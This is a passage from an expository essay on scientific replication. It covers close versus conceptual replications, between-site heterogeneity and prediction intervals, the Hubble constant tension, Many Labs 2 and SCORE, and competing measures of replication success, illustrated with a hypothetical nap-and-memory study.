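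A shorter version of Drummond's paper also appeared on a machine learning forum, where Soeren Sonnenburg, first author of the 2007 paper, replied that it was often hard "simply to replicate results". When another reader asked for an example, Drummond chose semi-supervised learning, in which a program learns to classify things from a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. Drummond said that researchers should use different software, data, parameters and machines to support the claim that unlabelled examples help, and that running the original program again would add no support.

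Suppose a paper reports that unlabelled examples raised accuracy by three percentage points, and a second team tests the claim with a different protocol and finds no gain. Differences in the software, data or parameters could be responsible, or a bug could have produced the original figure. If the team first reruns the original program and finds no gain there either, it has probably found the explanation in an afternoon. If the rerun does show the three-point gain, the team can change only the dataset and see whether the gain disappears. FORRT defends reruns because they take few resources and give researchers a foundation from which to move away from the original study step by step.

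The argument that rerunning an analysis takes too much effort has also weakened since 2009, because AI agents can now do much of the work. Drummond was right that a successful rerun leaves every systematic error in place, so a rerun is not enough by itself, but it takes so little time that it is still worth doing.

### The dispute in psychology

Psychologists have argued mainly about what researchers can learn from a failed conceptual replication. Some said that the shortage of direct replications did not matter, because conceptual replications were common and tested claims better. Pashler and Harris (2012), in *Is the Replicability Crisis Overblown?*, replied that researchers tend to blame a failed conceptual replication on whatever they changed, so they learn little from it. For example, a psychologist who tests whether naps improve memory for faces instead of words and finds no effect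 may decide that the face test was flawed and leave the results unpublished.

Conceptual replications can make a false claim look well supported when failed ones go unpublished. If naps do nothing and 40 teams each try a different unbiased test, on average one will find a significant benefit by chance, since the usual threshold allows a 2.5% chance of error in that direction. If the other 39 blame their tests and publish nothing, readers will see only the original finding and a conceptual replication that seems to confirm it.

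In *The Alleged Crisis and the Illusion of Exact Replication*, Stroebe and Strack (2014) argue that a failed exact replication shows that a finding did not recur but not why, so believers and sceptics can both keep their views. They also doubt that copying a procedure always repeats the original test. In a 1959 experiment on whether a harsh initiation makes people like a group more, women had to read obscene words aloud. Those words might just amuse students today, in which case an exact copy would no longer test the effect of embarrassment.

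Stroebe and Strack's main example is a 1996 study in which students walked more slowly down a corridor after seeing words associated with old age. A Belgian team repeated it in 2012 and found no effect. Stroebe and Strack suggest that the French words may have had other associations, or that slowness may no longer be central to how Belgians think of old people. They admit this is speculation. The Belgian team had checked that the words made people think of old people but had not checked whether they made people think of slowness. Testing that separately would have helped to show why the effect did not appear.

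A better theory can eventually explain such failures. A 1959 study found that people who say something they do not believe for a small reward come to believe it more. Psychologists needed about a decade to replicate this reliably. They succeeded once they realised that participants had to feel free to refuse and that the lie had to have bad consequences for someone else. Stroebe and Strack do accept exact replications for drugs and therapies, where the question is whether a particular treatment works, and for surprising findings with little theory behind them.

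They doubt that exact repetition helps to detect fraud, the one use Drummond allowed it. Stroebe and two co-authors had examined 40 fraud cases and found that replication had rarely helped to expose them. The fraudsters' own colleagues and assistants had usually reported them. Other researchers even replicated some of the results that the Dutch psychologist Diederik Stapel had invented, because he had taken care to make them plausible.

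Pashler and Harris have the better argument about failures, since changing the protocol adds one more possible explanation. But a success with a new method rules out flaws peculiar to the old one, so Stroebe and Strack are more convincing there. They go too far in suggesting that a false theory would soon come into doubt as researchers tested it in different ways, because that depends on researchers publishing their failures and believing them.

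A team can avoid much of the problem by running both protocols at once. It could randomly assign students to nap or read, and then to the original word test or a new face test.

| Original word test | New face test | Likeliest reading, if the samples are large |
|---|---|---|
| benefit | benefit | the effect does not depend on using words |
| benefit | no benefit | the effect is specific to the word test, or the face test is poor |
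| no benefit | no benefit | the original result was a fluke, or depended on something the team did not copy |
| no benefit | benefit | the word test no longer works as it did, or the face test has a flaw of its own |

Running the original test alongside the one with faces makes a failure on faces much harder to dismiss. Showing some faces once and others three times, as with the words earlier, would also help reveal a poor memory test.

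### Judging a repeat by the explanation it tests

Uygun-Tunc (2026) argues in *What is an informative replication?* that a replication is informative to the extent that it tests whether a false auxiliary assumption, rather than the hypothesis, explains the original result. Every experiment relies on such assumptions, for example that the marker is fair and that the word list measures memory. How closely the replication resembles the original is secondary, so researchers should not start by choosing between close and conceptual replication.

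Researchers can repeatedly confirm a false result if none of them tests an important assumption, as happened with N-rays. In 1903 the French physicist René Blondlot reported a new form of radiation, and many other French researchers reported confirming it. They all judged by eye whether a dimly lit thread had become brighter, which made it easy to see what they expected. The American physicist Robert Wood then secretly removed a prism that the apparatus needed, and the observers went on reporting N-rays. Wood had changed only one part of the experiment, but if the rays had been real, removing it would have made the effect disappear.

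Uygun-Tunc also criticizes most conceptual replications because researchers seldom say in advance which assumption they mean to test. A failure could then be due to any of the differences between the studies, and a success doesn't show which conditions the effect needs. This last criticism is too strong. If a replication succeeded using faces, with participants at home and a computer doing the marking, it would not show which change mattered, but it would make biased marking and noisy rooms much less plausible as explanations of the original result.

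The same goes for Uygun-Tunc's remark that a similar result under questionable assumptions "teaches us nothing". Such a result can still show that the first one was not due to chance. When chance is the most serious rival explanation, a close replication is the right test by Uygun-Tunc's own account.

### When 15 teams designed their own tests

*Crowdsourcing Hypothesis Tests* (Landy, Jia and colleagues, 2020) measured how much results depend on the choice of protocol. It tested five hypotheses about moral judgement, negotiation and prejudice, each supported by one unpublished study. Fifteen teams supplied 64 sets of materials, including the five originals, with 12 or 13 sets for each hypothesis. The teams that wrote new materials saw a neutral version of each question that did not reveal the original finding. About 7,500 Americans then completed the studies online, each randomly assigned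 to one version of each test.

For four of the five hypotheses, materials from different teams produced significant effects in opposite directions. The participants came from the same pool, so population differences could not explain the conflicting results. Chance could account for 1% to 24% of the variation among the designs, depending on the hypothesis.

Landy and colleagues then ran everything again with another 7,500 people from a different survey firm. The effects from the two rounds had a correlation of 0.92. Most materials thus gave similar results each time, though effects were often smaller in the second round. When the researchers combined the rounds, all five original findings replicated with their original materials, but only two had support across the full set of designs:

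| Hypothesis | Average effect across designs | 95% confidence interval | Supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| People say that they have automatic prejudices | 0.00 | −0.19 to 0.19 | no |
| Extreme first offers make a negotiator less trusted | 0.82 | 0.55 to 1.08 | yes |
| People admire someone who works without needing the money | 0.29 | 0.18 to 0.39 | yes |
| A sports league's ban on a drug matters more to people than a legal ban | 0.05 | −0.02 to 0.13 | no |
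| People who judge by moral rules rather than consequences are happier | correlation of 0.04 | 0.01 to 0.08 | no |

The effects are in standard deviations, except in the last row, which gives a correlation. The correlation was so small that even the researchers who had proposed the hypothesis were not persuaded.

The prejudice hypothesis shows how a flaw in a measure can survive close replication. The original questionnaire asked people whether they sometimes had prejudiced feelings that they disagreed with and could not prevent. Most said yes, as did most participants in both new rounds. Landy and colleagues concede that words like "sometimes" may have made it too easy to agree. When other teams asked about such prejudice in other ways, their participants on average did not report it.

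Poor design does not seem to explain the spread. Leaving out the 18 sets of materials that independent scientists rated least informative hardly changed the overall conclusions, and no team was consistently better than the others at getting the predicted effects. FORRT points out that design choices can change how much scores vary, and therefore the effect size in standard deviations. That could change an effect's apparent size but not its direction. A more serious possibility is that the hypotheses were vague enough for the teams to test different claims, as may have happened with the red cards.

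Five hypotheses are too few to show how often this happens in psychology. The teams also came from the organisers' own networks and had to use online studies of five minutes or less, which probably made their designs more alike. The average forecasts of 141 scientists who saw only the materials and sample sizes had a correlation of 0.71 with the observed effects, so it may be worth asking colleagues what they expect from a new protocol before paying to run it.

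### The Hubble constant

The Hubble constant is the present rate at which the universe is expanding. If it is 70, a galaxy one megaparsec away (3.26 million light years) is receding at 70 kilometres per second, and a galaxy twice as far away at 140. Matarese and McCoy (2024), in *When "Replicability" is More than Just "Reliability"*, use attempts to measure it to argue that science needs both close and changed-protocol replications. They compare three programmes:

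| Programme | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Planck | satellite measurements of the afterglow of the Big Bang, interpreted with the standard model of cosmology | 67.4 |
| SH0ES | distances to galaxies, using pulsating stars called Cepheids | 73.2 |
| Carnegie-Chicago | distances to galaxies, using red giant stars | 69.1 |

SH0ES and Carnegie-Chicago both build a "distance ladder". Astronomers measure the distances to the nearest stars by parallax and use them to calibrate a kind of star whose true brightness they can work out. They then calculate the distances to other galaxies from how bright such stars look there. These distances in turn calibrate supernovae, exploding stars visible much farther away. The two programmes differ mainly in the kind of star they use in the middle of the ladder. SH0ES uses Cepheids, whose true brightness follows from how fast they pulsate, while Carnegie-Chicago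 uses red giants that have reached the brightness at which helium in their cores ignites.

In the 2000s, measurements of the Hubble constant from Cepheids and from the cosmic microwave background agreed, but both had wide margins of error. Each group then repeated its own type of measurement with less uncertainty. Matarese and McCoy count these repeats as direct replications, despite the improvements, because the sources of systematic error stayed much the same. By the 2010s the margins no longer overlapped. The gap between Planck's 67.4 km/s/Mpc and SH0ES's 73.2 km/s/Mpc was 4.2 times the combined error.

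Astronomers needed both kinds of replication to discover this disagreement. The repeats narrowed the margins of error enough to make it noticeable. If astronomers had used only one method, they would have had a single, increasingly precise figure and no sign of a problem.

Planck and SH0ES have so little in common that the cause of their disagreement could be anywhere in either measurement, or in the cosmological model that Planck's figure depends on. Carnegie-Chicago partly overlaps with SH0ES, so comparing those two is more useful, much as ICARUS's shared equipment helped to locate OPERA's fault. A red-giant figure of 73 would have meant that the Cepheid measurements were probably sound, while 67 would have made them the most likely cause of the disagreement. The result was 69.1, which fell between the two and so helped less than astronomers had hoped.

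If the results had agreed, the comparison between Planck and SH0ES would instead have been the more useful one. Their agreement would have been strong evidence for the value they both found, because they were unlikely to share an error. Agreement between SH0ES and Carnegie-Chicago would have been weaker evidence, because a mistake in the parallax or supernova data could have affected both.

Pooling the measurements would have hidden the problem. Matarese and McCoy show a chart in which several decades of results look like a single distribution around a precise average, and they use it to argue against the Resampling Account's view that replications test only reliability. *The Local Distance Network* (Casertano, Anand and colleagues, 2025) is a consensus report on measuring the constant to about 1%, or 0.7 units. Such precision makes a gap of nearly six units harder to attribute to chance,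 but it cannot rule out a systematic error that nobody has thought of.

### Choosing what to change next

The rule for choosing the next study is to name the likeliest rival explanation of the result and alter the part of the protocol it depends on. Everything else should stay the same where possible. For the nap study, the choices might be:

| Rival explanation | What to change |
|---|---|
| The first sample was lucky | only the students |
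| The marker favoured nappers | hide the students' conditions from the marker |
| Noise disturbed the students who stayed awake | test everyone in the same quiet room |
| The word list happened to suit people who had slept | use several new lists |
| Students tried harder because they expected naps to help | tell a random half that naps usually impair recall |
| Reading magazines interfered with memory | have the comparison group rest quietly |

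Existing records can sometimes rule out a rival explanation before the team recruits more students. If the answer sheets contain an average of half a doubtful word each, biased marking could add at most half a word to the difference between the groups. It could not explain a benefit of 1.5 words, so the team should turn to the next explanation.

The team should also write down what each explanation predicts. If biased marking produced the whole effect, blind marking should give a result near zero, but if naps produced it, the result should stay near 0.30. The team should avoid any change for which both explanations predict the same result, even if it makes the new study look very different.

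## Finding out whether the result holds for other people, places and times

Suppose the psychologist moves the nap study to quiet rooms, hides from the marker which students napped, and finds a benefit of 0.25 standard deviations in a sample large enough to rule out chance. The protocol now looks sound, but the participants still come from one university. Someone has to run the same protocol with retired people, or with students in Osaka, to find out whether naps would help them.

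### Choosing the places and matching the protocol

The right sites for a replication depend on the claim being tested. For a claim about adults in general, 20 universities are a poor choice, because nearly all the participants would be young. Bonduriansky (2026), in *Replication and generalization in evolutionary ecology*, makes a similar point about animals, arguing that ecologists need broad replicability to generalise. This means finding consistent patterns across species that share the relevant attributes, whereas narrow replicability means getting consistent results within one species.

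Testing the original and new populations at the same time also helps. If a team tests retired people this year and compares them with students tested three years ago, either age or the passing of three years could explain a difference. Time of day is easier to study, because the team can randomly assign people to a morning or an afternoon session. To study historical change, researchers have to repeat the study at intervals and record what else has changed, because they can't assign people to different decades.

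The studies must also make the same comparison and use the same measure, which Slough and Tyson call harmonization. Slough and Tyson prove that harmonized studies have true effects with the same sign if and only if the mechanism works in the same direction in all the settings. They also prove that if the mechanism does work in the same direction everywhere, only harmonization guarantees that the studies' true effects will have the same sign.

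Suppose an hour's nap improves recall in both Boston and Osaka, and a three-hour nap makes it worse in both because people wake up groggy. If the Boston team tests one hour and the Osaka team tests three, the Boston team will find that naps help recall and the Osaka team will find that they harm it, even though naps work the same way in both cities.

Mismatched designs can also hide a real difference, like the one between the students in the noisy rooms and the nurses in the quiet hospital. They can even make a treatment that helps one group and harms another appear to benefit both.

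To compare the sizes of two effects, researchers need unbiased estimates and matched designs. If they already know that the effect is the same everywhere, they can instead use a difference in size to check whether the designs match. They cannot use a single comparison to find out both whether the effect varies and whether the designs match.

For designs to match, Slough and Tyson require them to play the same role in each setting, which can mean using different materials. A Japanese word list, for example, should be about as familiar and as easy to picture as the English one, which a literal translation might not be. The team should also report gains in words, not only in standard deviations, because the same gain would seem smaller in a population whose scores vary more. A gain of 1.5 words is 0.30 standard deviations where scores have a standard deviation of 5 words, but only 0.20 where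 it is 7.5.

Some people also have less room to improve. *The Importance of Heterogeneity in Large-Scale Replications* (Goldberg and van der Linden, 2020) describes an experiment on climate change that used the same message on three online platforms. In one version of the design, the effect ranged from 0.42 to 0.86 standard deviations, probably because participants on some platforms were more educated, more liberal or more familiar with the message, and so started with higher scores. In the nap study, someone who would recall 38 of the 40 words without a nap can gain at most two.

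No two studies match perfectly, and Slough and Tyson leave open how close the match must be. A small mismatch should matter little when the effect is large and changes gradually with the design, but it can easily reverse the sign of an effect near zero.

One recommended order is to run matched studies in several settings first, then vary the design within one setting, and only then change both together. This order suits a protocol that researchers already trust. If they suspect a flaw, they should vary the design first so that they don't repeat the flaw in 20 places.

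### Smaller, reversed or never there

Suppose 20 sites run matched nap studies with 200 people per group. Even if naps helped equally everywhere, the estimates would differ by chance, with a standard deviation of about 0.10. The between-site variance is the variance of the true effects, which remains after subtracting this chance variation. If the 20 estimates have a standard deviation of 0.18, the between-site variance is about

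0.18² − 0.10² = 0.0224.

Its square root, the between-site standard deviation, which papers usually call tau, is 0.15. Tau corresponds to s_L in the chemistry equation, but it measures real differences between populations rather than errors in the laboratories.

The average and the between-site standard deviation together distinguish several situations that people often confuse. The ranges in the table assume 20 sites with large samples, and the next part explains how to calculate them.

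| True situation | Average effect | Between-site standard deviation | Range for 95% of new sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly the same benefit everywhere | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.21 to 0.29 |
| A benefit everywhere, but of varying size | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.09 to 0.41 |
| A benefit in some places and harm in others | 0 | 0.20 | −0.40 to 0.40 |
| No effect anywhere | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first two rows both support the claim that naps improve memory, but a hospital deciding whether to pay for a nap room would want to know which row applied. The last two rows have the same average, but researchers should look for what distinguishes the places only if naps help in some and do harm in others, because there is no difference to explain if naps have no effect anywhere.

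A single failed replication in Osaka would fit either of the last two rows. It might also fit the second, if the effect there was real but too small for the study to detect. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers would need several sites, or one site with a large sample and a matched study of the original population alongside it.

### The average site and the next site

Now suppose 20 sites have each tested so many people that sampling error within a site is negligible. The average effect is 0.25 and the between-site standard deviation is 0.15. The standard error of the average is 0.15 / √20, or 0.034, so the 95% confidence interval for the average is

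0.25 ± 1.96 × 0.034, or about 0.18 to 0.32.

This interval describes the average over all sites of this kind. A hospital that is considering naps for its own nurses needs a prediction interval, which gives a range for the true effect at one new site. It has to include the variation between sites as well as the uncertainty about the average:

0.25 ± 1.96 × √(0.15² + 0.034²), or about −0.05 to 0.55.

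Naps clearly help on average, but they would do harm at about one new site in 20. Adding sites to the study would hardly change that proportion. With 200 sites, the interval for the average would shrink to between 0.23 and 0.27, but the prediction interval would still run from −0.04 to 0.54. The only way to narrow the prediction interval much is to find out why the sites differ. If most of the variation came from how often people normally nap, for example, researchers could predict the effect at a new site much more precisely if they knew how often people there nap.

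Using a factor of 1.96 assumes that the between-site standard deviation is known. Because it was estimated from only 20 sites, the prediction interval should be slightly wider, from −0.07 to 0.57. With five sites, it would run from −0.21 to 0.71. The calculation also assumes that the effects follow a bell curve and that the new site resembles the others. If all 20 sites were universities, the interval would not apply to a nursing home or to the hospital.

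*Kernel-based External Validity of Experimental Studies* (Matteucci and Neumann, 2026) defines external validity as the probability that two independent replications of the same size give results within a chosen tolerance of each other. Under a simple version of this definition, two new sites running the nap study with very large samples would have about a 65% chance of getting results within 0.20 of each other. This probability may be easier to explain to a hospital manager than a variance.

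### Many Labs 2

*Many Labs 2* (Klein and colleagues, 2018) measured this kind of variation for 28 psychology findings. Reviewers approved the protocols in advance, and the researchers registered their plans. The 15,305 participants came from 36 countries and territories and made up 125 samples, about half of which received each protocol. According to the Center for Open Science's *28 classic and contemporary psychology findings replicated in more than 60 laboratories* (2018), the median number of participants per finding was 7,157, compared with 112 in the original studies.

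With all the samples combined, 15 of the 28 findings had a statistically significant effect in the original direction, and 14 of those also met a stricter threshold of p < 0.0001. The median effect size was 0.60 standard deviations in the original studies and 0.15 in the replications.

The effects varied fairly little from one sample to another. Eleven of the 28 varied more than chance would easily explain, and most of these were among the largest effects on average. Only one effect had a between-site standard deviation above 0.20, and eight others had one near or slightly above 0.10. It made little difference whether people took part in a laboratory or online. Findings that failed to replicate overall failed in almost every sample, while those that did replicate generally appeared in most samples, though sometimes with different sizes.

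*Many Labs 2* describes a between-site standard deviation of 0.10 as slight. That description is reasonable for an effect that averages 0.60, since most sites would fall between 0.40 and 0.80. If the average is 0.15, the same variation would put most sites between −0.05 and 0.35, with some effects more than twice the average and a few in the wrong direction.

### Does context explain most failed replications?

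Researchers who defend an original finding often say that a replication failed because its participants or setting were different. Stroebe and Strack made this kind of argument about the Belgian students who did not slow down in the corridor. In 2016 Van Bavel and colleagues offered statistical support for such arguments. They rated how much each of 100 psychology studies depended on context and found that the more context-dependent studies had replicated less often, with a correlation of −0.23.

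Inbar showed in *The association between "contextual dependence" and replicability in psychology may be spurious* that a third variable, the field of psychology, could produce this correlation. Replications succeeded for 53% of the studies in cognitive psychology but only 28% of those in social and personality psychology, which were also rated as more dependent on context. Within each field, the correlation was close to zero (−0.04 and −0.08). Inbar accepts that cognitive studies may replicate more often because they depend less on context. But the two fields also differ in other ways, and the data are not enough to tell which difference matters.

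*Many Labs 2* is better evidence because it measured how much effects varied between sites. The median effect fell from 0.60 in the original studies to 0.15 in the replications. An effect that was 0.60 in a quarter of the places and absent in the rest would also average 0.15, but its standard deviation between sites would be 0.26. Only one of the 28 effects had a between-site standard deviation above 0.20, so differences between these samples cannot explain most of the drop.

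Goldberg and van der Linden object that *Many Labs 2* played down the variation it found. They point out that 12 of the 28 effects had medium or high heterogeneity on another measure, I², the percentage of the variation between estimates that is not due to chance. They also note that several replicated effects had the opposite sign in some samples, but this is weak evidence of real reversals. A typical sample had about 115 people for each finding, so an estimate comparing two equal groups would have a standard error of about 0.19. If the true effect were 0.15 everywhere, about one sample in five would give a negative estimate by chance.

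The argument that the observed variation is a lower bound is more persuasive, because the researchers worked hard to keep the materials and procedures the same. Ordinary studies of the same topic differ in both, so their results should vary more. But that variation would not show that the participants or places were responsible.

Others question how far the result extends beyond these effects and samples. *Practical Methodological Reform Needs Good Theory* accepts that the result counts against dismissing a failed replication in Topeka because the original study took place in Toledo. But it calls the 28 findings an "idiosyncratically selected subset of effects", so they may not represent the effects most likely to vary with culture. Goldberg and van der Linden give an example of an effect that does vary. Political ideology was closely related to scepticism about climate change in the United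 States, but only weakly in 24 other countries.

The choice of sites is also a limitation. In an exploratory comparison, *Many Labs 2* found little difference between Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic cultures and others. *Methodological concerns underlying a lack of evidence for cultural heterogeneity* found that the samples varied little in culture and gave low power to detect such differences. Its reanalysis with other measures of culture did not substantially change the conclusions, but low power would limit that check as well.

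Running a study at many sites also reveals little about change over time. If the obscene words from the 1959 initiation experiment no longer embarrass students anywhere, the effect will be small at every site today, and so will the variance between sites. The context explanation could therefore be right even when results are similar across sites.

Even so, there is evidence beyond these 28 findings against using context as a general excuse. *Kinds of Replication* cites an analysis of 68 effects from replications at many laboratories, which found little or no variation between sites in most cases. Someone who blames context for a failure should therefore test that explanation, as with the season in Loewi's frog experiments.

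### Materials that nobody sampled

A study can have thousands of participants at dozens of sites and still use only one example of what it claims to study. In *The generalizability crisis* (2020), Yarkoni argues that the overly broad claims mentioned earlier arise because psychologists usually analyse materials, tasks and instructions as fixed, even when they mean to generalise beyond them.

Yarkoni's main example is an experiment in which people watched a video of a crime. Some then described the criminal's face, while others named countries and their capitals. Those who had described the face were worse at recognising it in a line-up. In 2014 Alogna and colleagues repeated the experiment at 31 sites with over 2,000 people. They tested two conditions with different timing, confirmed the result in one, and called the effect "robust". But every site used the same video and line-up. Yarkoni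 says that, strictly speaking, the data show only that describing one particular face made it harder to pick out of one particular line-up.

Yarkoni then reanalysed the data, assuming that the effect would vary from one video to another. Even when the assumed variation was smaller than the variation between sites, the 95% interval included zero. Confidence in the original conclusion therefore depended on assuming that the choice of video hardly mattered. The reanalysis does not show that the effect is specific to that video, because nobody can estimate the true variation between videos from a study with only one.

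The nap study shows why more sites do not solve this. Suppose all 20 sites use the same word list, and the true effect varies between lists with a standard deviation of 0.15, the same as between sites. Any error from using an unusual list is the same at every site, so it doesn't average out. The usual calculation gives a 95% interval of 0.18 to 0.32, but a 95% interval for the average effect over all such lists runs from −0.05 to 0.55. If each site used a different list, the interval would be about 0.16 to 0.34.

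Simmons and Simonsohn (2019), in *Heterogeneity Is Replicable*, a post on Data Colada, tested how much a study's materials can affect its result. They showed Americans a rounded shape and a jagged one, and asked which of two Dutch baby names belonged to the rounded shape. People usually chose the girl's name, but the effect varied widely across 50 pairs of names, from 0.71 standard deviations for Nora and Thijs to −0.05 for Liz and Luca. When the researchers repeated all 50 tests almost two years later, the two sets of effects had a correlation of 0.77, close to the maximum of about 0.79 that sampling error would have allowed.

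The results for each pair were therefore about as repeatable as they could be, even though no single pair's result predicted the others well. Simmons and Simonsohn conclude that a close replication is still informative when results vary between materials, and that researchers should establish that a finding replicates before asking how far it generalises. They also agree that testing several examples of the materials within one experiment is valuable.

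*There is no generalizability crisis* (2022), a reply to Yarkoni, rejects the whole approach. It argues that nobody can define the full set of ways to measure or produce a hypothetical concept, and that such a concept is more than the procedures psychologists use to study it. It recommends that psychologists instead test their theories by trying to confirm or falsify them.

This is a good objection to treating every test of "memory" as a draw from some known population of tests, but it is much weaker for words, faces and videos. A team can draw word lists at random from a dictionary and state which words were eligible, without having to define memory. The same reasoning applies to the questions in a test for AI models.

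If each site had its own list, a difference between Boston and Osaka could come from the lists rather than the people. The team can avoid this by using the same 20 lists at every site, in carefully matched translations, and randomly assigning each site's participants to a list. The designs then match as Slough and Tyson require, and the team can estimate separately how much the effect varies between lists and between sites.

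## Judging whether the results agree and what a disagreement shows

Suppose a team tests naps on 50 students per group and finds a benefit of 0.50 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.20. Another team repeats the study with 313 students per group and finds a benefit of 0.12, with a standard error of 0.08. Researchers have many ways to decide whether the second result agrees with the first, and for this pair these lead to conflicting conclusions.

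### One pair of results, eight comparisons

| Measure | Question | The nap pair | Agreement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | Do both estimates have the same sign? | 0.50 and 0.12 | yes |
| Statistical significance | Do the new data support the claim on their own? | 0.12 is 1.5 standard errors from zero, short of 1.96 | no |
| Replication's 95% interval | Does the new study allow for an effect as large as the original estimate? | −0.04 to 0.28 excludes 0.50 | no |
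| Original's 95% interval | Did the original study allow for an effect as small as the new estimate? | 0.11 to 0.89 includes 0.12 | yes, just |
| Prediction interval | Could sampling error in the two studies explain the gap? | 0.08 to 0.92 includes 0.12 | yes |
| Pooled estimate | Do all the data together show a benefit? | 0.17, with an interval of 0.03 to 0.32 | yes |
| Small telescopes | Is the effect big enough for the original study to have had a fair chance of detecting it? | 0.12 is significantly below 0.30 | no |
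| Replication Bayes factor | Does the new result fit the original finding better than it fits no effect? | about four times as likely if there is no effect | no |

As Spence and Stanley explain in *Prediction Interval* (2016), a prediction interval gives the range of results that a replication could produce through sampling error alone. It therefore allows for the errors of both studies:

0.50 ± 1.96 × √(0.20² + 0.08²), or about 0.08 to 0.92.

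The pooled estimate is an average in which each study's weight is one divided by its squared standard error. The original gets a weight of 25 and the replication 156, so the result is

(25 × 0.50 + 156 × 0.12) / 181 = 0.17.

The small telescopes method uses the effect size that the original study had a 33% chance of detecting, which is 0.30 here. The replication suggests a smaller effect, so the original study was too small to provide good evidence of it.

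Heyard, Pawel and colleagues (2025), in *A scoping review on metrics to quantify reproducibility*, found 50 measures in use or under discussion and concluded that each addresses a different question. They also cite a simulation in which no measure performed best under all conditions.

Significance depends on sample size as well as the size of the effect. If the second team had tested 534 students per group and again found 0.12, the result would have been significant and most readers would have called it a success. *Statistical methods for replication assessment* gives an example in which an original estimate of 0.50 and a replication estimate of 0.15 are both barely significant, because the replication was more than ten times as large. The two results agree by this measure, although the second estimate is 70% smaller.

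Checking whether the replication's interval contains 0.50 ignores the error in the original estimate. Even if the two nap studies had the same true effect, chance would put the original estimate outside the replication's interval 47% of the time. Checks that use the original's interval or the prediction interval are too lenient when the original study is small, because the uncertainty in its estimate makes both intervals wide. Here, even a replication with a million students that found 0.12 would agree with the original by both checks.

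The pooled estimate includes the original result without adjusting it for possible publication bias. If the first team published only because its result was significant, that result is probably too high. The replication alone does not show a benefit.

A correspondence test can give an inconclusive result. It tests whether the two effects differ and whether any difference is smaller than a margin chosen in advance. The nap estimates differ by 0.38 with a standard error of 0.22, so the true difference could be anywhere from about zero to 0.80. With a margin of 0.20, the test can establish neither a difference nor a match, so the result is "indeterminate", which is the fairest description of this pair.

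### Results from 274 claims

The SCORE replications show how much the choice of measure matters across a large literature. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner and colleagues report attempts to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018. All the original results were positive. The median power to detect the original effect was 99.6%, so if the original estimates were accurate, small samples can explain few of the failures.

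The replications found a statistically significant result with the same pattern as the original for 55.1% of claims (95% confidence interval 49.2% to 60.9%), or 49.3% when each paper is weighted equally (43.8% to 54.7%). The percentages differ because the teams tested several claims from some papers, and those papers had higher replication rates on average. The equally weighted percentage is safer to use if claims from the same paper tend to succeed or fail together. For nearly 10% of papers, the replication found a significant result with the opposite pattern.

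The median effect, measured as a correlation, fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. The square of the correlation, which is the share of the variation in one variable that the other accounts for, fell by 82%. Some of this drop would be expected from the winner's curse, because only positive results were selected.

Across 13 measures, the success rate by paper ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%. The lowest figure came from checking whether the replication's interval contained the original effect, and the highest came from pooling the two studies. Pooling makes success more likely because every original study had already found a positive result. The measures also covered different sets of papers, because some require statistics that not every study provides. Only statistical significance could be used for all 164 papers.

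The measures ranked in a similar order in a very different field. *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Mathur and colleagues, 2021) compared 97 positive effects with their replications. The original effect fell inside the replication's confidence interval in 18% of cases, 43% of the replications were significant in the same direction, and 62% of the estimates were significant when the original and replication data were pooled. The direction matched in 79% of a slightly larger set of effects, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

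The choice of measure can also change which studies look more replicable. Some SCORE teams collected new data and others used existing data that the original researchers had not analysed. Judged by statistical significance, 48% of papers replicated with new data and 51% with existing data. Yet the median effect fell from 0.28 to 0.11 with new data, and only from 0.13 to 0.10 with existing data. The replications with existing data tested effects that were originally smaller and had somewhat less power on average, which may be why they did not produce many more significant results despite matching the original effect sizes more closely.

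### Choosing the measure to fit the question

In *There are 13 ways to analyse a replication study*, Lakens (2026) argues that nobody should want the median of 13 success rates, even though reporting all the rates and their median avoids taking sides. In Lakens's view, a replication revisits the original question with new data, so the analysis should follow from what the original researchers claimed. If they claimed that naps help on the basis of a significance test, the replicators should check whether the same test on the new data supports the same claim.

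Researchers usually treat the size of the effect as part of the claim too, so *How to analyze a replication study*, by Lakens and four colleagues, adds a second comparison to check whether the two effects differ by enough to matter. The replicators have to decide how large a difference matters. Lakens accepts that the other 11 measures are statistically legitimate, but says they answer different questions and rest on different ideas about knowledge.

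For the nap pair, this approach shows that the second team cannot repeat the claim that naps help and cannot tell whether its effect differs meaningfully from the original. This is more informative than a count of four measures for and four against.

The argument is strongest for a team testing a published claim. A hospital deciding whether to pay for a nap room instead needs to know how large a benefit to expect. It would do better to start from the replication's estimate and interval, since the original estimate is less precise and may have been published because it was high. In either case, the registered plan should state which measure will be used.

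SCORE's raters had no fixed rule for deciding whether a finding had replicated, but their verdicts correlated at 0.98 with statistical significance. Leaving the decision to judgement may therefore give nearly the same results as a significance test.

### Is a success rate of about half low?

Commentators often describe such rates as low, but Rubin objects in *Is a 55% Replication Rate Too Low, Too High, or Just Right?* (2026) that a rate can be low only relative to a target, and nobody has established one. Researchers could replicate nearly everything if they studied only what they already understood, but they would learn very little. A field exploring risky ideas should expect more failed replications than one testing treatments about to go into use. Tyner and colleagues also say the best rate is unknown.

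Rubin instead proposes comparing the observed replication rate with the rate people expect. In six projects that collected forecasts, people expected about 63% of findings to replicate, and about 50% did. Rubin doubts that an error of 13 percentage points amounts to a crisis and suggests that scientists could respond partly by lowering their expectations.

Rubin is right that the rate alone does not show how science should change. But we can compare it with the rate we would expect if the published effects were accurate. Errington and colleagues calculated that about 87% of their cancer biology replications should have been significant in the original direction if they were statistically consistent with the originals. The observed figure was 43%. This gap shows that readers cannot assume that the published effect sizes are accurate, though it does not show what the ideal rate would be.

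People can also predict, to some extent, whether a particular finding will replicate, and telling everyone to expect 50% would ignore that. According to the Center for Open Science, two methods of collecting human forecasts in SCORE correctly predicted about 76% and 78% of replication outcomes on their best-performing measures. Three automated methods were not consistently effective.

### Findings that pass one check may fail another

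SCORE also ran reproduction and robustness checks on some papers, and Miske, Aczel and their colleagues reported the results described earlier. Abatayo and 85 co-authors combined the evidence in *Assessments of Credibility in the Social and Behavioral Sciences* (2026). The three correlations between reproducibility, robustness and replicability were 0.30, −0.04 and −0.23, so passing one check is a poor predictor of whether a finding would pass another.

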